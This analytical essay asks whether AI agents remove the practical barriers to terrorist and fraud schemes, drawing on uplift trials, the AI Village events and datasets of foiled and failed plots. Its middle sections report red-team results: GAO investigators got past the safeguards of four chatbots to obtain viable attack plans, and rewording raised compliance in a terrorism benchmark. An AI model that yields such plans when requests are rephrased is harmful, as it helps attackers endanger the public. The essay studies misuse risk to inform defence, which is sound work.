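# Do AI agents remove the logistical and project-management barriers to harmful schemes?

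## What stands between a harmful intention and a harmful act, besides knowledge?

A person who intends a terrorist attack, a large fraud or an act of sabotage needs to know how to carry it out. They also have to settle on a plan, get what it requires, do things in a workable order, find helpers or manage without them, and keep going for weeks or months. These other requirements are the practical barriers to harm. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a study of how smaller wars add to catastrophic risk, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that such barriers have historically been the main obstacles, and that groups have rarely lacked only the knowledge to build a weapon.

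Most tests of AI misuse measure whether a model gives a malicious person knowledge they lacked. AI agents raise a broader question because they can do some of the work as well as explain it.

### Chatbots and agents

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, with little human direction, by using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account. A chatbot gives an answer, and a person then has to act on it. *AI Agents* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, gives an example from customer service, where a chatbot can tell a customer where an order is, while an agent can process a return using other software. Much of the difference comes from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and chain steps together, so the same model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

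GAO notes that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, and existing definitions differ slightly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, stress the ability to plan and adapt across long sequences of actions. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers tasks with uncertain outcomes and the delegation of work to other agents. An agent's degree of autonomy matters for misuse because an agent that stops for approval at every step leaves much of the project management to its user.

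In a letter of 17 March 2026 from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), August Pfluger, who chairs its counterterrorism and intelligence subcommittee, asked the GAO to review three questions: how AI has changed the ability of violent extremists and other illicit actors to conduct terrorist activities, how their use of it has changed the work of the agencies that try to stop them, and how those agencies work with technology companies. Pfluger named agentic AI alongside generative AI and described it as "autonomously planning, adapting, and executing tasks over time". He cites no cases and concedes that the challenges "are not well understood". None of his questions separates agents from chatbots, so a review could answer all three without addressing what agents add to planning and execution.

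### Uplift

Researchers use the term uplift for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available to them, such as a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) records its use for ordinary gains in performance as well as dangerous ones. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express harmful uplift as a ratio, *U* = HAI / H, where HAI is how well people do with AI and H is how well they do with conventional tools. A ratio of 1 means no gain, and a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with AI. If people can do the task only with AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, a result that Vaccaro and colleagues flag for the closest scrutiny.

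Knowledge uplift is uplift in the form of information or instructions, but a person can also get uplift without learning anything. A manager whose assistant books a flight gets to the meeting without learning about fares, and someone who delegates to an agent may likewise get further without gaining knowledge. A test that scores only what participants have learned would miss this. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies compare people with ordinary tools, AI working alone, and people working with AI. They include the AI-alone condition to catch cases in which the person merely passes on the model's output. With agents, that condition also shows how much of the task needs a person. They also recommend varying the scaffolding where possible, since uplift depends heavily on it.

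A person can know how something is done and still lack the tacit knowledge to do it, meaning skill that comes from practice and is hard to pass on in words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economic analysis that draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, treats tacit knowledge as something people gain by working beside someone more experienced. People usually need it to fill the gaps in written instructions. Kempkey and colleagues say that people who have fought in a war zone bring back tacit knowledge that a downloaded AI tool does not provide.

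AI models can now do some of this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Diagnosing a fault from a description is a good part of the help an experienced colleague gives, but the person at the bench still has to do the physical work.

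### The practical barriers in a harmless project

Organising a conference involves all five practical barriers, and AI agents have done something close to it twice. AI Digest runs the AI Village, an experiment in which models from several companies each have a computer and internet access and share a chat. Its *Season 2 Recap* describes a public event that four agents arranged in San Francisco in June 2025. Its *Village Echoes* covers another event in June 2026, in a model-written summary that may contain errors.

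Planning means breaking a goal into tasks, putting them in order and foreseeing what each will need. A conference needs a budget, a programme and a room of the right size. In 2025 the model o3 made up a budget that did not exist, and another agent negotiated with a venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500. A year later the agents drafted a running order, food plans and volunteer templates on the first day. On the second day, one agent reviewed the material from the viewpoint of a shy guest who would not ask for help, and found a station where that guest would get stuck.

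Procurement means obtaining the goods, services, money and permissions a plan needs. For an event, someone has to sign for the hall and pay for lunch. In 2025 the agents couldn't open some of the accounts they wanted because signing up required a phone number, identification or solving a CAPTCHA. By day 20 they still had no venue, and AI Digest's staff asked them to drop the search and pick a park. In 2026 an experienced event organiser, Larissa Schiavo, offered the agents two venues, signed the rental agreement for the one they chose and did the shopping.

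Scheduling means fitting tasks to one another and to dates that other people control. For example, an event's speaker may be free only on Tuesday, and the printer may need a week. In a separate project, the agents planned volunteer clean-ups in two parks. For one of them, San Francisco's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice, which faster planning would not have shortened. According to AI Digest, the agents postponed that clean-up, which also had fewer volunteers, and concentrated on the other.

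Coordination means getting several people to do their parts using the same, correct information. In 2025, o3 referred to a 93-person mailing list that had never existed, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover it, even though people in the chat repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A lone actor, someone who prepares and carries out an attack without a group's direct help, avoids this problem but has nobody to share the work with.

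Sustained execution means working on a project until it is finished, and noticing and fixing mistakes along the way. In 2025, o3's main task was to secure a venue, but it emailed only one in 26 days. On the night of the 2026 event, one agent twice said nothing when its turn came. More than 70 people had said they would attend that event, and 15 did. The year before, 23 people came to the event in the park.

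The planning improved between the two events. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* also reports that later agents in 2025 substantially outperformed earlier ones on long, open-ended goals. Neither event was a test of uplift, though. Schiavo already knew how to run an event, and nobody tested how Schiavo would have done without the agents. The 2026 event does show that the agents needed a person for the signature, the shopping and the room itself.

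A plotter would also have to work in secret, unlike an event organiser. In 2025, strangers in an open chat corrected the agents' mistakes and offered to make phone calls. Someone planning a crime cannot recruit help that way, and, as Kempkey and colleagues point out, every conversation with another person risks exposure.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The claim that AI agents help people get past these barriers has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, agents lower some of the barriers by helping a person plan faster, forget less, or do certain tasks without a helper. This could be true and make little difference to how many schemes succeed. In the strong version, agents remove the barriers, so a lack of organising ability or helpers no longer holds back anyone who has the intention and the knowledge. If that is true, many more people could carry out a complicated scheme.

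Kempkey and colleagues argue that someone who has help with planning must still acquire materials, build something and use it undetected. They call these obstacles the execution gap. As evidence, they point out that decades of freely available instructions did not produce a surge of sophisticated attacks. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as they also observe, few people want to commit such attacks, so attacks could be rare even if many people were able to carry them out.

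Kempkey and colleagues think agents could narrow the gap because they connect plans to action. Agents already design experiments and run them on robotic equipment in research laboratories, and they can carry out intrusions in computer networks with little human involvement. Using a capability in the physical world remains the least developed part. Kempkey and colleagues rate it a "realistic possibility" that AI-assisted planning raises the success rate of catastrophic attacks in the near term, and "likely or probable" later on. They stress that these ratings cover the direction of the change, not its size, so even the later rating supports only the weak claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is no firmer about biological and chemical weapons, and says it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still constrain people.

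Researchers could distinguish between the two claims by giving whole, harmless projects of equal difficulty to novices and experienced organisers, some with an agent and some without. If only the weak claim is right, the agent will save time or narrow the gap between the groups, but organising skill will still matter. If the strong claim is right, novices with an agent will finish about as often as experienced organisers, without anyone having to rescue the project halfway. Testing a single task would not be enough, because both claims predict better or faster work on it.

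Real plots offer another test. A plot fails if it goes wrong or the plotters abandon it because of their own errors or limits, and it is foiled if the authorities or others stop it before the plotters can carry it out. If agents removed the practical barriers, plotters who used them would rarely fail because of disorganization, delay or a lack of helpers, and most of their unsuccessful plots would be foiled ones. This test is hard to apply because abandoned plots often never come to light, and plotters who use agents may be more or less capable than those who don't.

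### A chain of stages

Some of the distance between the two claims is arithmetic. If a scheme needs *k* stages and every one must succeed, its chance of success is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where each *p* is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at the stages before it. Take an invented scheme with five stages, each with a chance of 0.5, and suppose that an agent improves some of them and leaves the rest alone.

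| Stages the agent improves | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5⁵ | about 3% |
| One, to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5⁴ | about 6% |
| Three, to 0.9 | 0.9³ × 0.5² | about 18% |
| Three, to certainty | 1³ × 0.5² | 25% |

With three stages at 0.9, the scheme is nearly six times as likely to succeed as before. That exceeds the uplift ratio of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect. But the scheme still fails more than four times in five. The two untouched stages limit its chance of success to 25%, however good the agent becomes at the other three. If either untouched stage were close to impossible, the agent's help would add almost nothing to the chance of success.

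Risk analysts use the same kind of multiplication on a larger scale. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) splits a misuse scenario into the number of people who might try, the attempts each makes in a given period, the chance that the sequence of steps succeeds, and the impact. The chain of stages determines only the chance of success. An agent that left the chance of success at 3% but led twice as many people to try would double the expected number of successes.

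The easiest mistake to make with this model is to assume that the stages are independent. Suppose that half of all plotters are capable and have a 0.9 chance of getting through each stage, while the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average at each stage is 0.5, as before. But the capable plotters succeed 59% of the time and the others almost never, so about 30% of all schemes succeed instead of 3%. If everyone then gets an agent that raises the chance at three stages to 0.9, the overall rate rises only from 29.5% to 29.9%, because the capable plotters did not need the help and the others still almost always fail at the remaining two stages. In the independent case, the same agent raised the success rate about sixfold, even though the average chances at each stage were the same.

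*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) partly addresses this problem with a Bayesian network, which links probabilities so that an AI system's benchmark scores affect the chances at several steps at once. Agents can also make steps depend on each other, because an early mistake, such as an invented budget or a wrong date, carries through to the steps after it.

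People also retry stages that fail. With three independent tries at each of the five stages, the chance of completing a stage rises from 0.5 to 0.875, and the whole scheme succeeds 51% of the time. An agent that made retries easier could therefore matter a good deal even if it were no better than a person at any single step. Retries have a drawback that the formula omits, because each may add to a plot's precursor activity, the observable conduct that prepares an attack, such as meetings, purchases or training.

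People also change their aims. A plotter who picks a simpler scheme, with four stages instead of five, raises the chance of success from 3% to just over 6%. That is slightly more than an agent achieves by raising the chance of success at one stage to 0.9. Simplifying takes no AI, so an elaborate scheme's low chance of success is weak evidence that its author will do no harm. An agent might even lead someone to choose an elaborate scheme over a simple one by making the elaborate one look manageable.

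## What have tests of AI misuse measured so far?

To model a scheme as a chain of stages using real data, researchers would need to know how often people complete each stage with and without AI. Most tests of AI misuse cover only the early stages of asking questions and writing a plan. A few include laboratory work, but the researchers buy the supplies beforehand.

Question sets show what a model will answer. Red-team exercises, in which testers play an attacker, show what a determined user can get out of the model. Randomised trials compare people who have AI with similar people who don't, so they are the only design of the three that measures uplift.

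### Question sets

A question set is a fixed list of requests that researchers give to a model. The model's answers are graded by experts or against a scoring guide that experts wrote. The test is easy to repeat, so it is good for comparing models.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, launched a set of this kind in July 2026. It sent 27 models requests based on real terrorist uses of AI. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) puts the number of requests at more than 2,300, while the launch text, included in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), puts it at "almost 2,500". About 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, and rewording them raised the share to 42%. Models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only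 about a third on some other subjects. Open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request.

An answer counts as "usable" if it would give a would-be attacker practical help. The launch text calls this uplift, but the benchmark has no comparison with people using a search engine. Each test was one request and one answer, so it leaves out the follow-up questions a person would ask to fit general advice to a particular place, date and budget.

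Tech Against Terrorism has since tested more than 130 models. Three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, published in October 2026. A model fails if it gives even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100. Three in five is a share of models, while the 32% in July was a share of answers, so the two figures don't show a trend.

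Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that a determined person will find most information anyway, and that models change "speed, ease and comprehensiveness". Single requests can't test this claim about practical barriers; researchers would have to time people as they planned. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that faster information is unlikely to make attacks more successful. Both could be right, since a person might plan faster and still fail at the same later stage.

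### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, GAO investigators posed as attackers and tried to get plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used generative AI platforms at the time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on 18 November 2026, describes the results. The two scenarios were a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators randomly assigned one scenario to each platform and ran each test once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

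All four platforms produced a plan, each in less than 12 hours. Their safeguards responded in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them each time. The plans included targets, locations and methods, but differed in how precisely they gave the timing. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) summarises the agency's table, in which both bombing plans had an exact date and time, one grid plan had only a season, and the other had no timing. The agency has not disclosed which platform produced which plan.

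The investigators judged whether the plans were feasible using research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a plan counted as viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions". The investigators did not test every step, and they found mistakes, such as a map with roads in the wrong places.

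The companies told the agency that they continually test and update their safeguards and had improved them since the spring. OpenAI told ABC News that the test used an older version of ChatGPT, and Google also said the test used earlier models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from its system.

The most important finding about practical barriers is that the information wasn't new. GAO says the platforms assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". If the facts were already available, the platforms helped by selecting them, fitting them to a place and putting them in order. A test of knowledge alone would have missed this planning work.

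The test had no control group of similar investigators doing the same job with a search engine, so "weeks or months" is an estimate and the actual time saved is unknown. The 12 hours also exclude the time needed to check the plan. GAO could watch the sites and consult a bomb squad commander, but a plotter would have to find the errors alone. Anyone who visited would notice a misplaced road, but only someone with experience would notice other errors, and that person would need the plan less.

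The investigators were also more skilled than many attackers would be, and the agency notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Kevin Walsh, its director of IT and cybersecurity, told reporters that the tests were not a statistically significant sample. Still, if the chance of success on each run had been below 47%, all four runs would have succeeded less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes the four platforms are interchangeable, and it applies only to testers as capable as these.

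The test covers only the planning stage of a scheme, because nobody tried to carry out any of the plans. If a project took four weeks of planning and twelve weeks of buying, building and waiting, cutting the planning to a day would shorten the project by about a quarter. That would raise the chance of success only if the plan were better or if people would otherwise have given up while planning. The number who give up at that stage could matter a great deal, but the test was not designed to measure it.

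### Trials of planning

Randomised trials supply the comparison that the covert test lacked. In an early trial, published by the RAND Corporation in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now out of date. With so few teams, the trial could also have detected only a large effect.

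Gupta and colleagues, who include researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial in which 527 non-experts planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had only public tools such as a search engine, and another had an unreleased AI model from the start. A third group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. The experts who scored the plans did not know which ones involved AI.

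Unusually, the trial scored the science and the logistics separately. Specialists in terrorism and organised crime estimated how likely an attacker was to manage the non-scientific part of each stage, including acquiring materials, equipment and people. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, equalled at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

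Only the radiological plans met this standard, with significant gains in technical scores when participants wrote plans from scratch. The chemical plans are more relevant to practical barriers, because the model did not improve their science but its help with revising them came close to the threshold on the non-scientific scores. Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers should analyse the two kinds of uplift separately. Developers later changed the model's training and content filters, and it no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

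These scores are still experts' guesses about written plans. The researchers gave each participant a target, a budget and a character to play. Nobody bought anything, so a plan's acquisition section could look convincing even if the first supplier would have refused the order.

The choice of comparison group also affects what a planning trial can show. Before releasing its model Beam, the AI developer Reflection ran a small trial comparing novices who used Beam with novices who used another AI model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that novices scored lower with Beam, though the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison helps to show whether Beam's release adds to a risk that Kimi K3 already poses, but not how much either model helps novices beyond what a search engine offers. Reflection also acknowledges that the trial did not capture tacit knowledge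 or access to materials and equipment.

### Trials in the laboratory

AI models did well at troubleshooting laboratory work on paper, but this did not show whether a novice could use such help to get results in a real laboratory. One of the researchers behind a later trial explains this in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet.

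Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. So few people finished that this is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favoured AI. Its users did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and AI users finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI users would be expected to get further without finishing more often if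 the models helped with early stages but a difficult later stage still stopped most people.

One finding is close to a measure of procurement. Participants had to pick their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner, but those requests were correct about as often as the other group's. This is a reason to be careful in interpreting the hours saved in the GAO's test, since faster work may not be more accurate.

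The trial otherwise removed most practical barriers. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Staff set the working hours and paid participants to attend, and the researchers blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help. These choices were sensible for a test of laboratory skill, but they meant that participants never had to find a supplier, arrange a day that suited someone else, or keep an unpaid project going after a bad week.

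Gains are larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. The samples were small, with 10 people who had no scientific or technical background and 47 who had one. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them.

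The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The evidence fits, although the 4.16 and 1.4 figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a ratio of accuracy and the second a ratio of completed tasks. Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, fit less neatly. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, a task closer to planning than to laboratory work. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

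All these trials used models that are now old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because better scaffolding or a link to automated laboratory equipment could change it.

### What the tests leave out

The GAO's test and the two largest trials reached the five practical barriers to different extents.

| Practical barrier | GAO | Gupta and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
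|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Investigators obtained plans and checked them | Novices wrote plans and experts scored them | Participants planned their own laboratory work |
| Procurement | On paper | On paper | Choosing from a stocked inventory |
| Scheduling | Dates in some plans | Not a separate score | Staff set the hours, participants ordered their tasks |
| Coordination | None | Finding people, on paper | None, as everyone worked alone |
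| Sustained execution | None | None | Eight weeks of paid attendance |

No AI agent made purchases, wrote to a supplier or followed up on a late reply in any of the three tests. A person asked for help and then carried out the next steps. The results therefore provide little evidence about delegation, which is the main thing agents add.

### A trial of ordinary projects

A trial using whole, harmless projects could distinguish the weak claim from the strong one, and would also measure these missing parts. For example, each participant could have eight weeks and $2,000 to put on a free bicycle-repair day for 30 people. They would have to hire a room, order tools and parts with different delivery times, and get three paid helpers who are available on different days to turn up prepared.

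The researchers would randomly assign participants to use ordinary software, a chatbot, or an agent with its own email account and a spending limit. If the chatbot and the agent ran on the same model, the difference between those two groups would show how much delegating tasks helps beyond getting advice. Each group would include novices and people who had organised events before. In another group, the agent would run the project and a person would only sign documents and collect deliveries.

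Such a trial would need a precise outcome. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoid "uplift" as a primary label for studies because it specifies neither the design nor the quantity that researchers want to estimate. In this trial, that quantity could be the share of participants who hold the event on the agreed day, within budget and to a fixed standard. Assessors would apply the standard without knowing who had used an agent. Researchers would also record when each stage was finished, how many hours the participant worked, and every time an outsider rescued the project.

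Every project should face the same setbacks, such as a supplier cancelling in the third week and a helper dropping out in the sixth. Without them, the trial would test planning and purchasing but barely test sustained execution.

When few participants can finish a task, as in the laboratory trial, a study can need many more people to detect an improvement. If 30% of novices could finish without AI, about 90 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. If only 5% could finish, the same chance of detecting a rise to 10% would take more than 400 per group. A pilot could find a project of suitable difficulty. Showing that an agent closes a 20-point gap between novices and experienced organisers would take roughly twice as many people per group as detecting a 20-point gain among novices alone.

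Even a good result would not apply directly to crime. An agent might help a plotter less than it helps the organiser, because a plotter needs secrecy and may face suspicious suppliers. Or it might help a plotter more, because the organiser could have asked friends instead. The researchers could test this second possibility by forbidding half of each group to ask anyone outside the project for help.

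## Why do terrorist plots fail?

Records of real terrorist plots include things that a trial with harmless projects could not test, including the role of the police. The largest datasets end in 2021 or earlier, before AI agents could have helped plotters, so they show what stopped people who had to do their own organising.

Disorganisation seems to have stopped few terrorist plots. In the datasets that count foiled and failed plots separately, the authorities or members of the public foiled at least five times as many plots as failed through the plotters' own errors. But these counts understate the practical barriers, because plotters who are arrested early have no chance to make mistakes later, and those who quietly give up seldom enter the records.

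### Foiled and failed plots

*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) presents the largest of the datasets, compiled for START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland. It covers 1,201 premeditated property crimes and violent plots in the United States from 1990 to 2021, coded from news reports, court records and other public sources. A plot counted as successful if someone used a weapon, even if the attack fell short of its aim. By that measure, about 43% succeeded. Police foiled about 50% before anyone could attempt an attack, and just over 8% failed because of a mistake or a faulty weapon.

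START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 US plots from 1993 to 2017. One plot could have several outcomes, since part of an attack may work while the police prevent the rest. Fifteen plots succeeded completely, and police, relatives or bystanders foiled 82% at least in part. Sixteen involved a failure, defined as the plotters making a mechanical mistake or changing their minds, and only six of those had no other outcome.

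*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets at home and abroad between 1987 and October 2010. Someone other than the attackers thwarted 128. The attackers tried and failed in 15 cases and called off the attack in 9. In the other 24, the reason for the failure was unclear.

| Dataset | Foiled by others | Failed or called off |
|---|---|---|
| START, 121 jihadist plots | 82% | 13% |
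| Jensen and colleagues, 1,201 plots of all kinds | about 50% | just over 8% |
| Jensen and colleagues, mass-casualty plots only | 64% | 8% |
| Dahl, 176 unsuccessful plots | 73% | 14% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. START's two categories overlap, and Dahl left out successful attacks. *American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) classifies plots by how far they got, so a plot counts as foiled if the plotter gives up early and as failed if the police stop it at the last moment.

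None of these datasets has a category for poor planning. Dahl's figures come closest to separating plots that failed because of technical problems (about 9% of unsuccessful plots) from those the plotters gave up on (about 5%). Bad planning may have caused some of the technical problems. A badly organised plot that the police discover counts as foiled, even if it would have failed anyway.

How often terrorist plots fail depends on the kind of plot. *What Went Wrong* (2025), a comparison of unsuccessful and completed far-right plots in the United States, starts from the observation that terrorist plots fail more often than they succeed. Jensen and colleagues found that 77% of property crimes succeeded by their measure, compared with 28% of plots to kill or injure four or more people. The most recent US count, in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks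 Across the US* (2026), is nearly even, with 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots.

### Early arrests hide later failures

Suppose that 100 groups plan attacks, the police stop 80 of them early, and 8 of the remaining 20 bungle the attempt. Bungling then ends 8% of all the plots, but 40% of those the police didn't stop. Leaving out the foiled plots gives a better measure of how often plotters fail through their own mistakes.

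Of the 22 plots in START's jihadist data in which nobody intervened, seven (about a third) failed wholly or partly. The equivalent rate is 16% for all the plots that Jensen and colleagues recorded, and 23% for mass-casualty plots. These rates may underestimate how often plots would fail if nobody intervened, because the plotters whom the police caught may have been less competent than the rest.

Gruenewald and colleagues compared jihadist killings with unsuccessful plots from 1990 to 2014. Excluding the 2002 Beltway sniper murders, about 38% of the killings involved at least one offender who had travelled abroad to train or fight, compared with 23% of the unsuccessful plots, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that unsuccessful plotters may lack knowledge, skill, resources or opportunity, and they doubt that the people police stop are the same kind of people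 as those who kill.

The failure rate among plots that the police did not foil also fell, from about 28% in 2001–2010 to 13% in 2011–2021, based on figures from Jensen and colleagues. Between the same two periods, the share of all plots that involved explosives fell from nearly half to less than a third, while the share involving firearms nearly doubled. Plotters probably failed less often because they attempted simpler attacks. If so, many had already avoided some of the practical barriers without any help.

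Some plots counted as "successful" still failed to cause mass casualties. Plotters used a weapon in 28% of mass-casualty plots, but only 9% of all such plots caused the four or more casualties that define the category. About two-thirds of the attacks that went ahead therefore fell short of that threshold.

### How the authorities find out

Jensen and colleagues recorded how police first learned of each plot they foiled. In mass-casualty cases, a member of the community tipped off the police 33% of the time, and a relative or friend did so about 10% of the time. Informants or undercover officers accounted for 25% of cases, separate criminal investigations for 14%, and surveillance for only 2%.

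In START's data on jihadist plots, surveillance was the main means of foiling the plot in 36% of cases, informants in 29%, and tips from the community or family in 17%. Dahl found that informants, undercover agents or public tips helped stop 66 of the 89 domestic plots that others thwarted, while intercepted calls, emails or internet activity helped stop 11.

Researchers disagree partly because they record different moments in the same investigation. Dahl describes a plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, which came to light in January 2006 when the plotters took a training video to a shop to be copied and an alarmed employee told the police. The FBI then placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months before making arrests. The case involved a tip, informants and surveillance, so its category depends on whether researchers record the first alert or the main means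 of stopping the plot.

The authorities often learn of a plot before there is much to organise. START could establish the stage of discovery for 114 jihadist plots. The authorities discovered 61 of them when the plotters had only communicated their intent, and another 30 when the attack was under way. *Why Some Terrorist Attacks Succeed and Others Fail* (Schneier, 2008) quotes an analysis that similarly found the authorities rarely catch terrorists in the act, except when equipment fails.

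Jensen and colleagues conclude that many plotters are stopped because they cannot keep quiet around family, friends and acquaintances. The line between foiled and failed plots is therefore partly artificial, since a plot that police foil after a tip from a relative has also failed through the plotter's own indiscretion. This is a personal failing rather than an organisational one, so better scheduling would not correct it.

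### Long preparation and ambitious plans

START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) offers the most direct evidence on preparation. It examines 504 US plots from 1980 to 2015, using the American Terrorism Study, a database built from federal court cases. The paper counts partial successes as successes and both foiled and failed plots as unsuccessful. It measures planning time from the first known preparatory act to the planned date of the attack.

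| Measure | Group | Plots | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | Up to 21 days | 60 | 83% |
| | 22–90 days | 47 | 66% |
| | 91–120 days | 16 | 38% |
| | Over 120 days | 139 | 60% |
| Known preparatory acts | 0–2 | 147 | 68% |
| | 3–5 | 64 | 61% |
| | 6–10 | 50 | 54% |
| | More than 10 | 81 | 23% |

One explanation is that each day gives somebody another chance to notice the plot, but a constant daily risk would predict far fewer successes among long plots. If exposure were the only cause of failure and every day carried the same risk, an 83% chance of getting through 21 days would imply a chance of 0.83^(120/21), or about 35%, of getting through 120 days. Plots that took even longer should have succeeded less often still, yet 60% of them succeeded. The dip at 91–120 days is based on only 16 plots, and combining them with the longer plots gives a success rate of 57%.

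The success rate of plots falls more steadily with the number of preparatory acts than with planning time. This is consistent with people noticing what plotters do rather than how long they take. The pattern with time may be less steady because people who plan for many months may be more capable than those who act within weeks, and because little may happen on most days of a long plot.

Differences in ambition could also explain this pattern, because elaborate attacks need more preparation and have more parts that can go wrong. Data from IUPUI, a former public university in Indianapolis, support this. Of the most sophisticated attacks, 56% followed six or more preparatory acts, compared with 15% of the least sophisticated. The more sophisticated incidents also failed more often.

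Jensen and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They classed bombings and assassination attempts as difficult plots. Their odds of success were 82% lower than those of other violent plots, even after allowing for informants, tips, the type of target and whether the plotters had obtained a weapon. So difficulty itself seems to matter. But the model did not include planning time, so it cannot show how much exposure over time adds.

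Training for the attack and watching the target had no statistically significant effect in that model. But the estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error for training runs from cutting the odds of success by two-thirds to almost doubling them. The variables also record only whether plotters did these things, not how well, so the result is weak evidence about the value of good preparation.

Investigators can also lengthen the record of a plot's preparation. The FBI let the Fort Dix plot run for more than a year, and one informant recorded over 100 hours of conversation. START's researchers found most preparatory acts in indictments, so a plot that the FBI follows closely may show many, while an attacker who acts alone and dies may leave few. Part of the link between long preparation and failure therefore exists because detection adds to the record, rather than because long preparation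 leads to detection.

Missing data have the opposite effect. START could measure planning time for only 262 of the 504 plots. Of those, 65% were successful, compared with 60% of the 475 plots for which it knew the number of participants. If plotters are arrested early, there may be no planned attack date with which to calculate planning time.

Overall, the evidence suggests that elaborate plots fail mainly because they are ambitious rather than because they take a long time. An agent that only saved a plotter three months of planning would therefore probably do little to help an elaborate plot succeed.

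### Plotters with and without helpers

In the American Terrorism Study, plots with one participant succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 61% for those with two or three and 73% for those with four or more. START's researchers suggest that a group can divide the preparatory acts among its members, so that each attracts less attention. They call this explanation largely conjecture. It also assumes that groups and individuals need about the same number of acts, which is doubtful given IUPUI's figures. In those, 52% of incidents planned by four or more people involved at least six acts, while 54% of those planned by one person involved two or fewer.

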